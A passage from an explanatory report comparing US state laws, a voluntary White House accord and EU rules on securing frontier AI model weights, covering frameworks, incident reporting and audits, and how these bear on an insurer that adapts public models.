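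| California SB 53 (in force) | A framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Follow the published framework | No required outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No required outside audit |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | A safety framework | Similar to California and New York | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
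| White House accord (voluntary) | No published framework among the dated commitments | Form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

The EU's rules cover access itself in the most detail. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and authorise only the people and software that need the weights. They may use other measures that work equally well. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duty and show in some other way that it does.

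California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by publishing a modest framework and following it. However, the law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it. A company that promised two-person approval and then let one engineer copy the weights alone would be in a worse legal position than one that had promised less.

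New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes Illinois's SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits will reveal more about access if the auditors get complete exports and logs than if they get only the developer's policy and a few chosen examples.

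Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the deadlines of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until those standards exist, the auditors will have to use other criteria, such as the companies' own policies.

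None of these rules is aimed at a company like the insurer, which adapts public models for its own use. The EU's separate duties for high-risk systems could affect it if it used AI to set prices for life or health insurance. Emerging Europe reports that the EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, but says a company that can't list its AI systems in 2026 will struggle to document them in 2027. For now, the insurer's access obligations come mainly from privacy law and its contracts. Customers may also ask for a certificate such as HITRUST's before they trust it with their data.
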